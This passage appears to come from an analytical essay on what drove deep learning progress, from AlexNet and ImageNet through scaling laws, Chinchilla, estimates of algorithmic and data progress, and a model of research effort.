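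The best network had five hidden layers and 12 million weights. It misread 35 of the 10,000 test digits, an error of 0.35%. Training took 114.5 hours on a graphics card and would have taken more than six months at a fortieth of the speed. A smaller network, with two hidden layers and 1.3 million weights, had an error of 0.49%. Depth alone did not improve on the best result, as a network with nine hidden layers of 1,000 nodes each had an error of 0.44%.

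The previous record error rates were 0.39% and 0.40%, both from more complicated methods. The new network misclassified only four or five fewer digits, a difference that could easily be luck. But the result shows that a plain network could at least match the specialised methods, despite the vanishing gradients that had discouraged earlier researchers. In *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011), the same group reduced the error to 0.31% by combining several networks.

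Cireşan and colleagues concluded that progress in hardware "may be more important than advances in algorithms and software". They estimated that computing power per euro had been growing 100- to 1,000-fold per decade. Their experiment supports the conclusion for digits, where distorted copies can stand in for new data. Making those copies took some human judgement, such as rotating 1s and 7s less than other digits because the two look alike. Harder recognition tasks needed real images, because distorting photographs of cats cannot produce a photograph of a leopard.

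### ImageNet and AlexNet

Jia Deng, Fei-Fei Li and colleagues introduced ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs, in 2009. Most earlier collections had tens of thousands of pictures. ImageNet grew to more than 15 million in about 22,000 categories, labelled by workers recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. From 2010, an annual competition used about 1.2 million of the images for training, in 1,000 categories. Its main measure was top-5 error, the share of test images for which the correct label is not among a system's five best guesses.

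Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton describe the network that won in 2012, later known as AlexNet, in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. The network had 60 million parameters in eight layers, five of them convolutional. A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position in an image, so a network that learns to detect an edge in one corner can detect it anywhere. Training took five to six days on two graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. The competition entry, a variant of this network, had a top-5 error of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

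Convolutional networks had existed since the 1980s, and backpropagation was older still. Krizhevsky and colleagues point to hardware and data in explaining their own work. They say that such networks had been "prohibitively expensive" to apply on a large scale to high-resolution images, and that ImageNet was large enough to train one without severe overfitting.

But the other contestants had the same images and could have bought the same graphics cards. Hinton's 2015 lecture slides, *Introduction to Deep Learning & Deep Belief Nets*, list an error rate of 16.4% for AlexNet and between 26.1% and 29.5% for the next four groups. Those groups used heavily hand-engineered, multi-stage systems in which learning adjusted only a few parameters of the early stages. More data and faster chips were of limited use to systems that learned so little.

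The explanation therefore depends on which results are compared. Graphics cards and ImageNet can explain why a convolutional network won in 2012 and not in 1995, but not why the University of Toronto beat the University of Tokyo. The Toronto group had a method that could use extra computation and data to improve accuracy.

### The case for new ideas

Many researchers at the time credited new ideas, especially pretraining, which Hinton, Simon Osindero and Yee-Whye Teh published in 2006. The first layer of a network learns to model unlabelled inputs. The researcher then freezes its weights and trains a second layer to model the first layer's outputs, and so on for each further layer. Finally, backpropagation adjusts the whole network using labelled examples. The layers already detect useful features by then, so gradient descent only has to refine them.

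Pretraining had successes before AlexNet. In 2009, Mohamed, Dahl and Hinton used it for a speech-recognition network that got 23.0% of phonemes wrong on a standard test, compared with 24.4% for the best earlier system. In the abstract of a talk, *Deep Learning for Images, Soundwaves, and Character Strings*, Hinton proposed pretraining as the solution to both scarce labels and difficult optimisation. Pretraining also needed fast hardware. Another of his abstracts, *How to learn an object recognition system with millions of parameters*, describes systems that learned about 100 million parameters in a few days on GPUs, from far fewer than a million labelled images.

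AlexNet did not use pretraining. It started from random weights and learned only from labelled images, and Krizhevsky and colleagues described it in their competition slides as "entirely supervised". The Swiss digit networks had not used pretraining either. By 2015 Hinton thought that pretraining was unnecessary for optimisation, though it helped a lot when labels were few compared with parameters. ImageNet supplied the labels, so pretraining had partly been a substitute for missing data. It may still have mattered historically by giving people a reason to keep working on deep networks.

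Better starting weights are harder to dismiss, since weights that are too small or too large both cause vanishing gradients. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio published a simple rule for keeping signals at roughly the same strength: draw each weight at random between −r and r, where

r = √(6 / (n_in + n_out))

and n_in and n_out are the numbers of nodes in the two layers that the weights connect. For two layers of 1,000 nodes, r is about 0.055. Cireşan and colleagues had drawn all their weights between −0.05 and 0.05. For the connections between the hidden layers of their best network, the rule gives values of r from 0.037 to 0.063, so their choice was close to what Glorot and Bengio recommended. Their success with "old" backpropagation may owe something to that choice, and someone who started with much smaller weights might have concluded that the graphics card was no help. The newsletter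 post *Ilya on deep learning in 2015*, by Interconnects, draws a similar lesson from a talk by Ilya Sutskever, one of AlexNet's authors. A bad initialisation limits a model's final performance even if the data are perfect.

Two other ideas, rectified linear units and dropout, went directly into AlexNet. A rectified linear unit outputs its input if the input is positive and zero otherwise. Its slope is 1 for every positive input, which counters vanishing gradients. For each training example, dropout switches off each node in certain layers with a probability of one half. This reduces overfitting because no node can depend on particular others being present.

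### What AlexNet's own tests show

Krizhevsky and colleagues tested several of AlexNet's features by comparing networks with and without them, mostly on data from the 2010 competition. "Points" are percentage points of error.

| Feature | Effect |
|---|---|
| Rectified linear units | A small network reached 25% training error on CIFAR-10 six times faster |
| Twice as many filters in most convolutional layers, on two cards | 1.2 points lower top-5 error |
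| Rescaling each node's output by its neighbours' | 1.2 points lower top-5 error |
| Overlapping pooling regions, which summarise nearby outputs | 0.3 points lower top-5 error |
| Random changes of colour | Over 1 point lower top-1 error (first guess wrong) |
| Random crops and mirror images | Substantial overfitting without them |
| Dropout | Substantial overfitting without it, but about twice as many training iterations with it |

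The three top-5 gains add up to 2.7 points, compared with AlexNet's 10.9-point lead in 2012, although gains measured one at a time need not add up exactly. One of the three came from using a larger network, which needed the second card. The true benefit of size was probably greater than that gain, because the smaller network was more than half the size of the larger one. The minor refinements therefore explain little of the lead. Most of it must have come from training a large convolutional network on a million images, together with whatever made that workable.

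Rectified linear units helped make large networks workable by cutting training time sixfold. At the growth rates that Cireşan and colleagues estimated, hardware would have taken two and a half to four years to provide the same saving. Krizhevsky and colleagues write that they could not have experimented with such large networks using traditional units.

A rough calculation shows how hardware and ideas combined. If a graphics card is 40 times as fast as a processor, as it was for the digit networks, one processor would have needed 400 to 480 days to do the work of AlexNet's two cards. With the cards but without rectified units, training would have taken 30 to 36 days if the sixfold ratio held. Without either, it would have taken six and a half to eight years. On a logarithmic scale, the cards account for about 70% of the time saved, but this is only a rough guide because both ratios come from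 other networks. The calculation also ignores computer clusters, another source of computation. *Building High-Level Features*, an experiment on frames from YouTube videos, used a large cluster to increase the dataset, model and computation together.

The largest gap in the evidence concerns dropout, because the tests don't give the error of a full-sized AlexNet without it. If overfitting would have forced the group to use a much smaller network, dropout might deserve a large share of the credit. The same is true of the random crops, an older technique that made the training set 2,048 times larger, though with very similar copies. The digit networks of 2010 worked without dropout, but they had an almost unlimited supply of distorted images. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and only 1.2 million photographs to train on, so it needed some way to limit overfitting.

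### Hinton's list of what had been wrong

Hinton's 2015 slides list four reasons why backpropagation had disappointed people in 1986:

1. The labelled datasets were thousands of times too small.
2. The computers were millions of times too slow.
3. Researchers "initialized the weights in a stupid way".
4. They used the wrong type of non-linearity.

The list supports both explanations, because it names two missing inputs and two missing ideas. It is also a participant's recollection, and its numbers are imprecise. In the 2012 lecture, Hinton had said that computers were thousands of times too slow and datasets hundreds of times too small. About three years later, his estimate of the shortfall in computing was a thousand times larger. The larger estimate fits the hardware record better. At the rates that Cireşan and colleagues gave, computing power per euro would have grown between 160,000-fold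 and 60-million-fold from 1986 to 2012.

Some of the four items could have been fixed earlier than others. In 1986, no insight could have made computers a million times faster, but researchers could have tried different starting weights or a function as simple as max(0, x). Those changes would have helped the small networks of the time to train, though probably not to recognise photographs. This difference is the best argument for treating inputs as the main explanation, but it also suggests that the shortage of compute hid the value of the ideas. When an experiment takes months, researchers can try few variations, and an improvement that only shows up in large networks will look useless.

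### The Bitter Lesson and its limits

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, generalised the point in his widely read essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). He claims that 70 years of AI research show that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He says researchers have repeatedly built their own knowledge of a problem into a system, which helped at first. Progress then levelled off, and a rival approach eventually overtook the system by using far more computation for search or learning.

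His examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Many chess researchers had tried to encode human understanding of the game, and were dismayed when a machine based on massive search beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the vocal tract in the 1970s, and deep learning later relied even less on such knowledge.

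In Sutton's account, stalls happen regularly to methods that depend on human knowledge, and end when computation becomes cheap enough for a more general method. But he attributes this pattern to the exponentially falling cost of computation, and people who expect a stall think that decline will slow. If it does, his essay gives no reason to expect the next stall to end as soon as earlier ones did. Sutton also selects fields in which using more computation succeeded, and does not count attempts in which a great deal of computation achieved little.

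AlexNet only partly fits the argument of Sutton's essay. It learned its own features rather than using hand-designed ones, as Sutton recommends. But Krizhevsky and colleagues chose convolutional networks because even ImageNet was too small to specify the problem, so they wanted prior knowledge "to compensate for all the data we don't have". Convolution builds in the knowledge that an object looks much the same wherever it appears in an image. Sutton acknowledges that modern vision systems keep convolution and certain invariances. Some human knowledge therefore survived because it made learning easier, and how much of it a method can contain and still count as general is a matter of judgement.

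The economist Brad DeLong republished Sutton's essay in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST* (2025). He agreed that general methods plus compute keep winning, but asked which problems are similar enough to search and learning for scale to work, and what researchers should do when current models reach diminishing returns on the others. Sutton's four fields are not enough to answer these questions, because games provide a clear result and the speech and image systems had large collections of examples to learn from. Whether scale will work on tasks with neither is still an open question.

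### How hardware selects ideas

Sutton treats computation as helping any method general enough to use it. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) argues that hardware and software also determine which ideas get the chance to succeed. She says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it suits the available machines rather than because it is better than the alternatives. Examples from early computer science show how good ideas can look like failures until suitable machines exist.

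Raina and colleagues found that the same graphics card made a large, densely connected layer 73 times faster, a layer of small patches ten times faster and some sparse coding only five times faster. The sparse coding comparison used different software, so the ratios are not strictly comparable. A researcher choosing between these models in 2009 had a strong incentive to pick the one with large matrices, even if another would have learned more from each operation. Hardware also shaped AlexNet's design. Its designers split the network between two cards because it didn't fit on one, and let the halves exchange information only at certain layers to limit traffic.

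*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies Hooker's idea to both AlexNet and current models. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, suit current chips, and chip designers now optimise for transformers. Alternatives such as diffusion, which generates text by refining a whole passage in repeated steps, might be better in the long run but lack efficient hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that researchers write algorithms for hardware that is not yet widely available, which would give manufacturers a reason to build it.

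The hardware lottery can support either side of the argument about a stall. If chips stop improving, the field will have spent years on one family of methods and have no mature alternative ready. But if hardware strongly influenced which methods succeeded, many ideas have never been properly tested, and some of them may need less computation. The success of convolutional networks in 2012 shows that they worked well on graphics cards, but not that they were the best use of that number of operations.

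### What the next shortage would be

Krizhevsky and colleagues wrote at the end of their introduction that all their experiments suggested results would improve "simply by waiting for faster GPUs and bigger datasets". Chen Sun and colleagues tested the prediction about data in 2017, in *Revisiting Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data in Deep Learning Era*, by training networks on 300 million images from a Google collection with automatically generated and often incorrect labels. Performance on recognition tasks rose with the logarithm of the number of images, with no sign of levelling off at 300 million.

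More data helped, but each further gain of the same size required multiplying the amount of data by a constant factor, much as with compute under a typical scaling law. If increasing the dataset from 30 million to 300 million images produces a certain gain, getting that gain again would take 3 billion images.

However, faster graphics cards alone could not make networks deeper. By 2015, the obstacle was the networks' design, as Kaiming He and colleagues showed with residual networks.

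It is hard to predict a future stall from what happened in 2012. AlexNet needed graphics cards and ImageNet, which supports the claim that computing power and data were necessary for the boom. But it also needed a method that could use them, and we can't tell from 2012 which requirement will be the hardest to meet next time. It could be chips or data, as people who predict a stall assume, or it could be a design flaw that someone fixes cheaply. The same uncertainty applies to the expectation that more compute will keep working. Vapnik mistook a shortage of computing power for a weakness of neural networks. A laboratory that relies too heavily on the example of 2012 could make the opposite mistake and buy more chips when its models need a different design.

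## Experiments on what compute, data and algorithms contribute

AlexNet combined faster hardware, a larger dataset and several new methods, so its success does not show how much each contributed. Since 2017, researchers have tried to measure each contribution by training many networks that differ in only one or two respects. Their results test two premises of the argument for a stall: that past gains came mainly from growing inputs, and that each further gain needs more of them than the last. They also help show whether better algorithms could sustain progress if compute stopped growing.

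### Scaling laws from 2017 to 2022

According to *Scaling Properties of Speech Language Models* (2024), Hestness and colleagues had found by 2017 that the performance of deep learning often depends predictably on model size, dataset size and compute. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, measured the relationship over a much wider range. They trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters on between 22 million and 23 billion tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). When data and training time were plentiful, the loss followed a power law in the number of parameters, N:

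L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

Doubling the parameters multiplies this loss by 2^−0.076, or about 0.95. The exponent for compute was 0.050, so a hundredfold increase multiplies the loss by about 0.79. Varying the network's ratio of width to depth by a factor of 40 changed the loss only slightly. Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from the trends at the top of their range, though they noted that the loss must flatten out before it reaches zero.

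A developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and a longer training run. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND operations. Kaplan and colleagues recommended using most of any extra compute to make the model larger. With ten times the compute, they would make the model 5.5 times larger and train it on only 1.8 times as many tokens. Developers largely followed this advice, and most of the biggest models of 2020 to 2022 trained on about 300 billion tokens, whatever their size.

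In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) showed that this advice was wrong. They trained more than 400 models with up to 16 billion parameters and found that model size and data should grow at the same rate. They attributed the earlier result partly to learning rates. Engineers usually lower the learning rate during a run, and a model halfway through a long run does worse than one whose schedule ends at that point. Kaplan and colleagues had used one schedule length for every model, which made short runs look worse than they needed to be. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) summarises work by other researchers, who trace the disagreement to how Kaplan and colleagues counted parameters and operations and tuned the training.

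Hoffmann and colleagues tested their rule by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. They used the same amount of compute as had been used for Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

They also fitted a formula for the loss:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which even an ideal model would have because text is not perfectly predictable. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited number of tokens. A and B set the size of these two terms, while the exponents α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow.

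The published constants contained an error. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the training runs by reading the colours of the dots in a chart. They noticed that the published formula called for about 70 tokens per parameter, although the original team's other two methods, and Chinchilla itself, used about 20. Rounding caused part of the problem. The rest came from the program that fitted the curve, which had stopped before it reached the best fit, as Hoffmann and colleagues later confirmed. The corrected formula is

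L = 1.8172 + 482.01/N^0.3478 + 2085.43/D^0.3658

and it agrees with the 20-token rule. Its digits suggest more precision than it has, since the standard error of the constant 2085.43 is about 1,293. But the practical advice seems sound, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* confirms it after disturbing the original analysis in several ways.

### What a hundredfold rise in compute buys

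The table applies the corrected formula to a model with a billion parameters trained on 20 billion tokens, then to two successive hundredfold increases in compute. Each increase allows ten times as many parameters and ten times as many tokens.

| Parameters | Tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 0.357 | 0.356 | 2.53 |
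| 10 billion | 200 billion | 1.2 × 10²² | 0.160 | 0.153 | 2.13 |
| 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 0.072 | 0.066 | 1.96 |

The first increase lowers the loss from 2.53 to 2.13. The typical (geometric mean) probability that the model assigns to the correct next token therefore rises from about 8% to 12%. An ideal model would assign about 16%.

The avoidable part of the loss, meaning everything above 1.8172, falls from 0.71 to 0.31 and then to 0.14. Each hundredfold increase in compute removes about 56% of what is left. Multiplying the input by a fixed factor always brings the same percentage reduction, which is the defining feature of a power law. Adding a fixed amount reduces the loss by less each time. A developer at the second row who uses another 1.2 × 10²² operations only doubles the compute and removes about 12% of the avoidable loss.

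The absolute reductions in loss shrink even when compute keeps multiplying, from 0.40 for the first hundredfold increase to 0.18 for the second. Progress measured by loss would therefore appear to slow throughout the boom, but progress measured by time horizon might not. In Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's tests on Llama and Qwen models, multiplying compute by a given factor multiplied the time horizon by a nearly constant factor. In 2020, Neil Thompson and colleagues predicted from curves like those for loss that further gains would soon become unaffordable.

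The formula also implies that even an infinitely large model trained on 20 billion tokens could not get its loss below 1.817 + 0.356, or about 2.17, which is higher than the loss of the 10-billion-parameter model in the table. Under this formula, a shortage of data would stall progress in the loss however many chips a company bought, unless it found a way to learn more from each token.

*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the 20-token rule is optimal only for a fixed training budget, and that many companies deliberately train smaller models for longer because these are cheaper to run. Training a 10-billion-parameter model on 2 trillion tokens uses as much compute as training a compute-optimal model with about 32 billion parameters. The formula gives a loss of 2.04 for the smaller model and 2.03 for the larger one, so the company accepts a slightly higher loss in exchange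 for a model a third of the size.

All these figures are less certain at the top of the range. The third row of the table lies beyond the models that Hoffmann and colleagues used for the fit. The irreducible loss depends on the text, and estimates from other studies range from 1.68 to 2.01, a spread larger than the entire avoidable loss in the third row. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, advises treating a scaling law as a local description of the data rather than a universal theorem, because different ranges can have different slopes.

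### Why a small fall in loss can matter

The corrected formula gives a loss of 2.00 for Gopher and 1.97 for Chinchilla, a difference of less than 0.03 before rounding. Yet Chinchilla did substantially better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic and professional subjects. It answered 67.5% of the questions correctly, more than seven percentage points above Gopher.

One reason is that the loss is an average over every token, and most tokens have little to do with whether an answer is right. Suppose one token in a hundred decides whether a calculation is correct, and a better model raises the probability of the correct token from 10% to 90%, so that it is usually right instead of usually wrong. The loss on that token falls by 2.2, but the average loss falls by only 0.022.

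The effect is larger on long tasks. On a task of 50 steps, raising the success rate per step from 90% to 99% raises the chance of completing it from about 0.5% to about 60%.

A model can also reduce its loss by predicting things that nobody cares about, such as the layout of web pages. We therefore cannot use a scaling law for the loss to predict when a particular skill will appear or whether the next hundredfold increase will be worth its price, and diminishing returns in the loss are weak evidence of diminishing returns in usefulness.

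### How much came from better algorithms

Scaling laws describe what more compute achieves with a given method. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates how much the methods themselves improved, using published results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. It starts from the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues but replaces the actual numbers of parameters and tokens with "effective" numbers that grow exponentially with a model's publication date. For example, if better methods let a 2020 model match a 2019 model with half the compute, the 2020 model's effective compute is twice its actual compute.

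In the best fit, algorithmic progress alone doubled effective compute every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval: 4.5 to 14.3 months). At this rate, pretraining (the initial training on large amounts of text) would have become about 22,000 times more efficient from 2014 to 2023. Later work usually quotes the figure for 2012 to 2023. Actual compute grew about a millionfold from 2014 to 2023. Multiplying the two gives a 22-billion-fold increase in effective compute. On a logarithmic scale, growth in actual compute accounts for slightly under two thirds of that increase.

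Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern with a second method, Shapley values, which average what each factor adds over all the orders in which the factors could be introduced. Larger models and datasets explained 60 to 95% of the improvement in performance, and algorithms explained 5 to 40%. The share due to algorithms fell over time, from about 41% between a 2012 recurrent network and a 2016 LSTM to about 13% between a 2018 Transformer and Gopher. The rate of algorithmic progress showed no clear decline, so Ho and colleagues think the share fell because spending on compute rose sharply, not because researchers ran out of ideas.

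The premise that inputs drove most of the gains fits these data fairly well, at least for language models. The figure of 22,000 is less certain. Ho and colleagues call it a naive extrapolation and say they never directly observed even a 10,000-fold gain between two models in their data. New methods and larger models tended to arrive together, which makes their effects hard to separate.

The fit also assumes that every laboratory had equally good methods at any given date, which Parker Whitfill has argued could badly distort the estimate. Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, concedes in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* that the true growth rate might be up to nine times slower, and calls the objection "potentially quite a devastating rebuttal".

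### Taking the improvements apart

If pretraining became 22,000 times more efficient, it should be possible to identify the inventions responsible. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tried to do this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, which they released in November 2025 and have since revised. They began with ablations on a Transformer with 3.6 million parameters. In each ablation, they swapped one component for an older version and measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss.

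| Newer component | Older component | Gain in training efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Normalising signals before each attention step | Normalising them afterwards | 87% |
| AdamW optimiser | Plain stochastic gradient descent | 87% |
| Rotary encoding of word positions | Sinusoidal encoding | 44% |
| SwiGLU activation function | GeLU | 17% |
| Recent learning-rate schedules | Earlier schedules | Under 5% |

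Multiplying even these modest individual gains overstates their combined effect. When the group reverted four components at once, the individual gains multiplied together predicted a 3.43-fold loss of efficiency, but the actual loss was 1.33-fold. The group compares this to putting a Model T Ford engine in a modern car. The hybrid would run worse than the original Model T, so anyone who used it to judge modern engines would overestimate their value.

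At this small scale, the modern Transformer was about 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the type of recurrent network that dominated language modelling before 2017. The group used published estimates for three improvements they had not tested: a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts designs, which use only part of the network for each token; 3 for better datasets; and 1.6 for better ways of dividing text into tokens. Multiplied together, the four gains come to about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

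They then looked for improvements whose benefit depends on scale. They trained Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million, and fitted a scaling law to each family, taking the irreducible loss as 1.9:

Transformer: L = 1.9 + 86.2/C^0.093

LSTM: L = 1.9 + 39.7/C^0.067

The Transformer's larger exponent means that its loss falls faster as compute, C, increases. Setting the two losses equal shows that the compute an LSTM needs to match a Transformer grows as the Transformer's compute to the power 0.093/0.067, or about 1.39. The Transformer's advantage, the ratio of the LSTM's compute to its own, therefore grows by a factor of 10^0.39, or roughly 2.4, with each tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute. With these rounded constants, an LSTM needs about 6 times as much compute as a Transformer trained with 10¹⁵ operations, 15 times as much at 10¹⁶, and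 more than 3,000 times as much at 1.3 × 10²², the scale that Gundlach and colleagues use for leading models in 2023.

Their own figure for the 2023 scale is 3,360-fold, which they divide as follows.

| Change | Gain at 2023 scale | Share on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to Transformers sized by Kaplan's rule | 352-fold | 72% |
| From Kaplan's rule to Chinchilla's | 3.7-fold | 16% |
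| All the other improvements they tested | 2.6-fold | 12% |

The second change also depends on scale, because the shortage of training data under Kaplan's rule worsens as models grow. Together, the first two changes account for 88% of the reconstructed gain. The 3.7-fold estimate for the second uses the rounded constants that Besiroglu and colleagues found to fit poorly. With the corrected constants, the estimate is about 2.4-fold. Since the combined gain of the two changes comes from the experiments, this correction would only attribute less of it to the sizing rule and more to the Transformer.

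### How far to trust the extrapolation

The largest model in these experiments had 29 million parameters, thousands of times fewer than Gopher. The final runs took three days on eight graphics cards. Epoch AI points out that the LSTM runs used fewer than 10¹⁷ operations, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the LSTM's trend to about 100,000 times more compute than was measured.

At that distance, small errors in the slope produce very large errors in the estimated gain. When the group varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, holding the measured losses at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. An earlier calculation in the same project had given 6,930-fold for the period. The exact total therefore means little, but the two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every version of the sensitivity test.

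Evidence from other studies on the slopes is mixed. In 2021 Droppo and Elibol found that Transformers had a steeper scaling law than LSTMs in speech recognition. But in 2022 Bansal and colleagues compared pure Transformers with Transformer-LSTM hybrids on translation and found little difference in how the loss fell with more data. Researchers have also spent years learning how to scale Transformers well and have hardly tried with LSTMs, so a better-tuned LSTM might close some of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge this, and say that searching through settings at every scale would have needed too much compute.

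The study also stops at 2023 and leaves out reinforcement learning, which has contributed much of the progress since. Its results cover one decade of pretraining, and the next large gain may not follow the same pattern.

### If compute slowed, would algorithms slow too?

If the two slopes are right and training compute grows fivefold a year, the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows about 1.9-fold a year (5^0.39), even if nobody invents anything new. If compute only doubled each year, the advantage would grow 1.3-fold a year, and if compute stayed constant, it would not grow at all. A forecaster who measured the 1.9-fold growth and called it algorithmic progress might therefore wrongly expect it to continue on a fixed stock of chips.

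Estimates of algorithmic progress depend heavily on the baseline used for comparison. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers trained with ever more compute. These models appear to become 63% more efficient each year when compared with LSTMs, but they are always about twice as efficient as ordinary Transformers, so that comparison shows no annual progress. Both results are correct, but only the comparison with ordinary Transformers helps show whether today's developers are finding better methods.

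A shortage of compute could also make good ideas harder to recognise. At 10¹⁵ operations, the Transformer needed about a sixth of the LSTM's compute, a useful saving but too small to suggest a gain in the thousands. An invention might even do worse than existing methods in small tests and outperform them only at a scale that few laboratories can afford. Slow computers in the 1980s similarly made it hard to see the value of better starting weights and activation functions.

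None of this rules out inventions that work at constant compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* agrees that algorithmic progress has historically depended on growing compute, but also reports that such progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2's loss by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about 2.5-fold a year towards a fixed target. GPT-2 was already a Transformer, so the largest item in the MIT group's list cannot explain any of this gain. The group's remaining items give about a tenfold gain, or 90-fold with the published estimates for mixtures of experts, data and tokens. Some of the difference may come from the three extra years, and some from code that runs faster on the same chips. Even so, a 700-fold improvement at a modest scale is difficult to reconcile with the view that algorithmic progress for small models has been slow.

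### Higher estimates of recent progress

Estimates based on recent models are mostly higher than the one from 2024. Epoch AI has collected them, including a 2025 estimate by Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and a follow-up by Anson Ho and colleagues the same year. The table gives the factor by which the compute needed for a fixed level of performance falls each year.

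| Estimate | Yearly factor | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 3 | 1.5 to 64 |
| Whitfill and colleagues, 2025 | 3 | 2 to 40 |
| Ho and colleagues' follow-up, 2025 | 6 | 2 to 50 |
| Scher, 2025 | 20 (median of the direct measurements: 16) | 2 to 200 |
| Anson Ho's own best guess, including later training stages | 10 | 2 to 50 |

These ranges are enormous. One common approach is to pick a level of capability, find the models that reach it, and measure how fast their training compute falls over time. Often there are only a few such models. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, it would be a 244-million-fold improvement. Developers also tune models to do well on popular tests, which would make progress look faster than it is.

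The newer estimates are not strictly comparable with the MIT group's figure of about 2.1-fold a year. They cover later years, are based on tests of ability rather than loss, and include some of the gains from training after pretraining. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, can also inflate an estimate, although Epoch AI notes that some studies try to exclude distilled models and still find very fast progress. DistilBERT kept 97% of the capability of an earlier model, BERT, with about 3% of its training compute, but it relied on BERT having already been trained. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but doesn't by itself show that the most capable models could improve without more compute.

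Another reason Ho finds a rate of tenfold a year odd is that it would imply a millionfold gain in efficiency over the almost six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, whose designs are not very different. He thinks scale-dependence explains part of the gain. Better data may explain much of the rest.

### Is it mostly data?

In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* (2025), Beren Millidge argues that better data explains most of the progress that is called "algorithmic" because compute cannot explain it. Early language models learned from loosely filtered web pages. Later models learn from heavily processed text, much of it generated by other models and aimed at the tasks developers care about. According to Epoch AI's account of his argument, he also cites the money spent on training data, including the more than $1 billion in revenue of Surge AI, a supplier. The studies of 2024 and 2025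 could not settle the matter, because better learning methods and better text can both help a model learn more from each token, and the studies' data do not distinguish between them.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, tested data and model recipes separately. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection from each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the different combinations with up to 10¹⁹ operations, and scored them on ten fairly easy tests. At the largest budget, moving from the 2019 data to the 2025 data was equivalent to multiplying compute by 12.0, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe was equivalent to multiplying it by 3.7.

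This supports Millidge and fits the small gains in the MIT group's ablations. But the two improvements together raised efficiency by only 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years, whereas multiplying their separate gains would give 44-fold. The two studies can both be right, because the experiment starts in 2019, after the Transformer arrived, and so leaves out the change that Gundlach and colleagues consider most important.

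Patel and Han doubt that their ratio holds for the largest models. Filtering helps a small network a great deal because it has little capacity to waste on poor text. A large network can learn from much more text, and strict filtering might leave it with too little. They also think that newer recipes helped mainly by keeping very large training runs from breaking down, a benefit that a comparison of small runs cannot detect.

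If better data is the main source of pretraining progress, a compute slowdown might matter less, because cleaning and generating text takes skilled people and some experimental compute but doesn't require each training run to be larger than the last. Ho notes that models improved over the past year without much growth in training compute, which he thinks better data explains more easily than scale-dependent inventions do. But most of the collections that Patel and Han compared are selections from the same web archive, and developers can only improve a fixed archive so far. After that, pretraining would need new sources or text written by models, which Patel and Han did not test. If synthetic text adds little, they expect the main driver of pretraining progress to stall, though they say they have no particular reason to think it will.

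## Research effort: are improvements getting harder to find?

Better algorithms and better training data come from research effort. If that effort grows, progress can stay steady even as improvements get harder to find, so economists compare the rate of progress with the effort behind it to judge whether this is happening. Effort has grown fast. According to estimates collected in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, staff numbers at the leading laboratories rose two- to threefold a year from 2023 to 2025.

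### A model of research

Most of this work uses a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, A is algorithmic efficiency (the inverse of the compute needed to reach a given level of capability) and R is research effort:

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) R^λ

Dividing by A shows that the percentage growth rate is proportional to R^λ / A^β. The exponent λ sets how much research speeds up when more effort is applied at once. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the speed. If λ is 0.5, the speed rises by only 41%, perhaps because people duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β sets how quickly improvements get harder to find as they accumulate. If β is 0, a team of constant size keeps improving A at the same percentage rate indefinitely. If β is 1, the growth rate halves each time A doubles.

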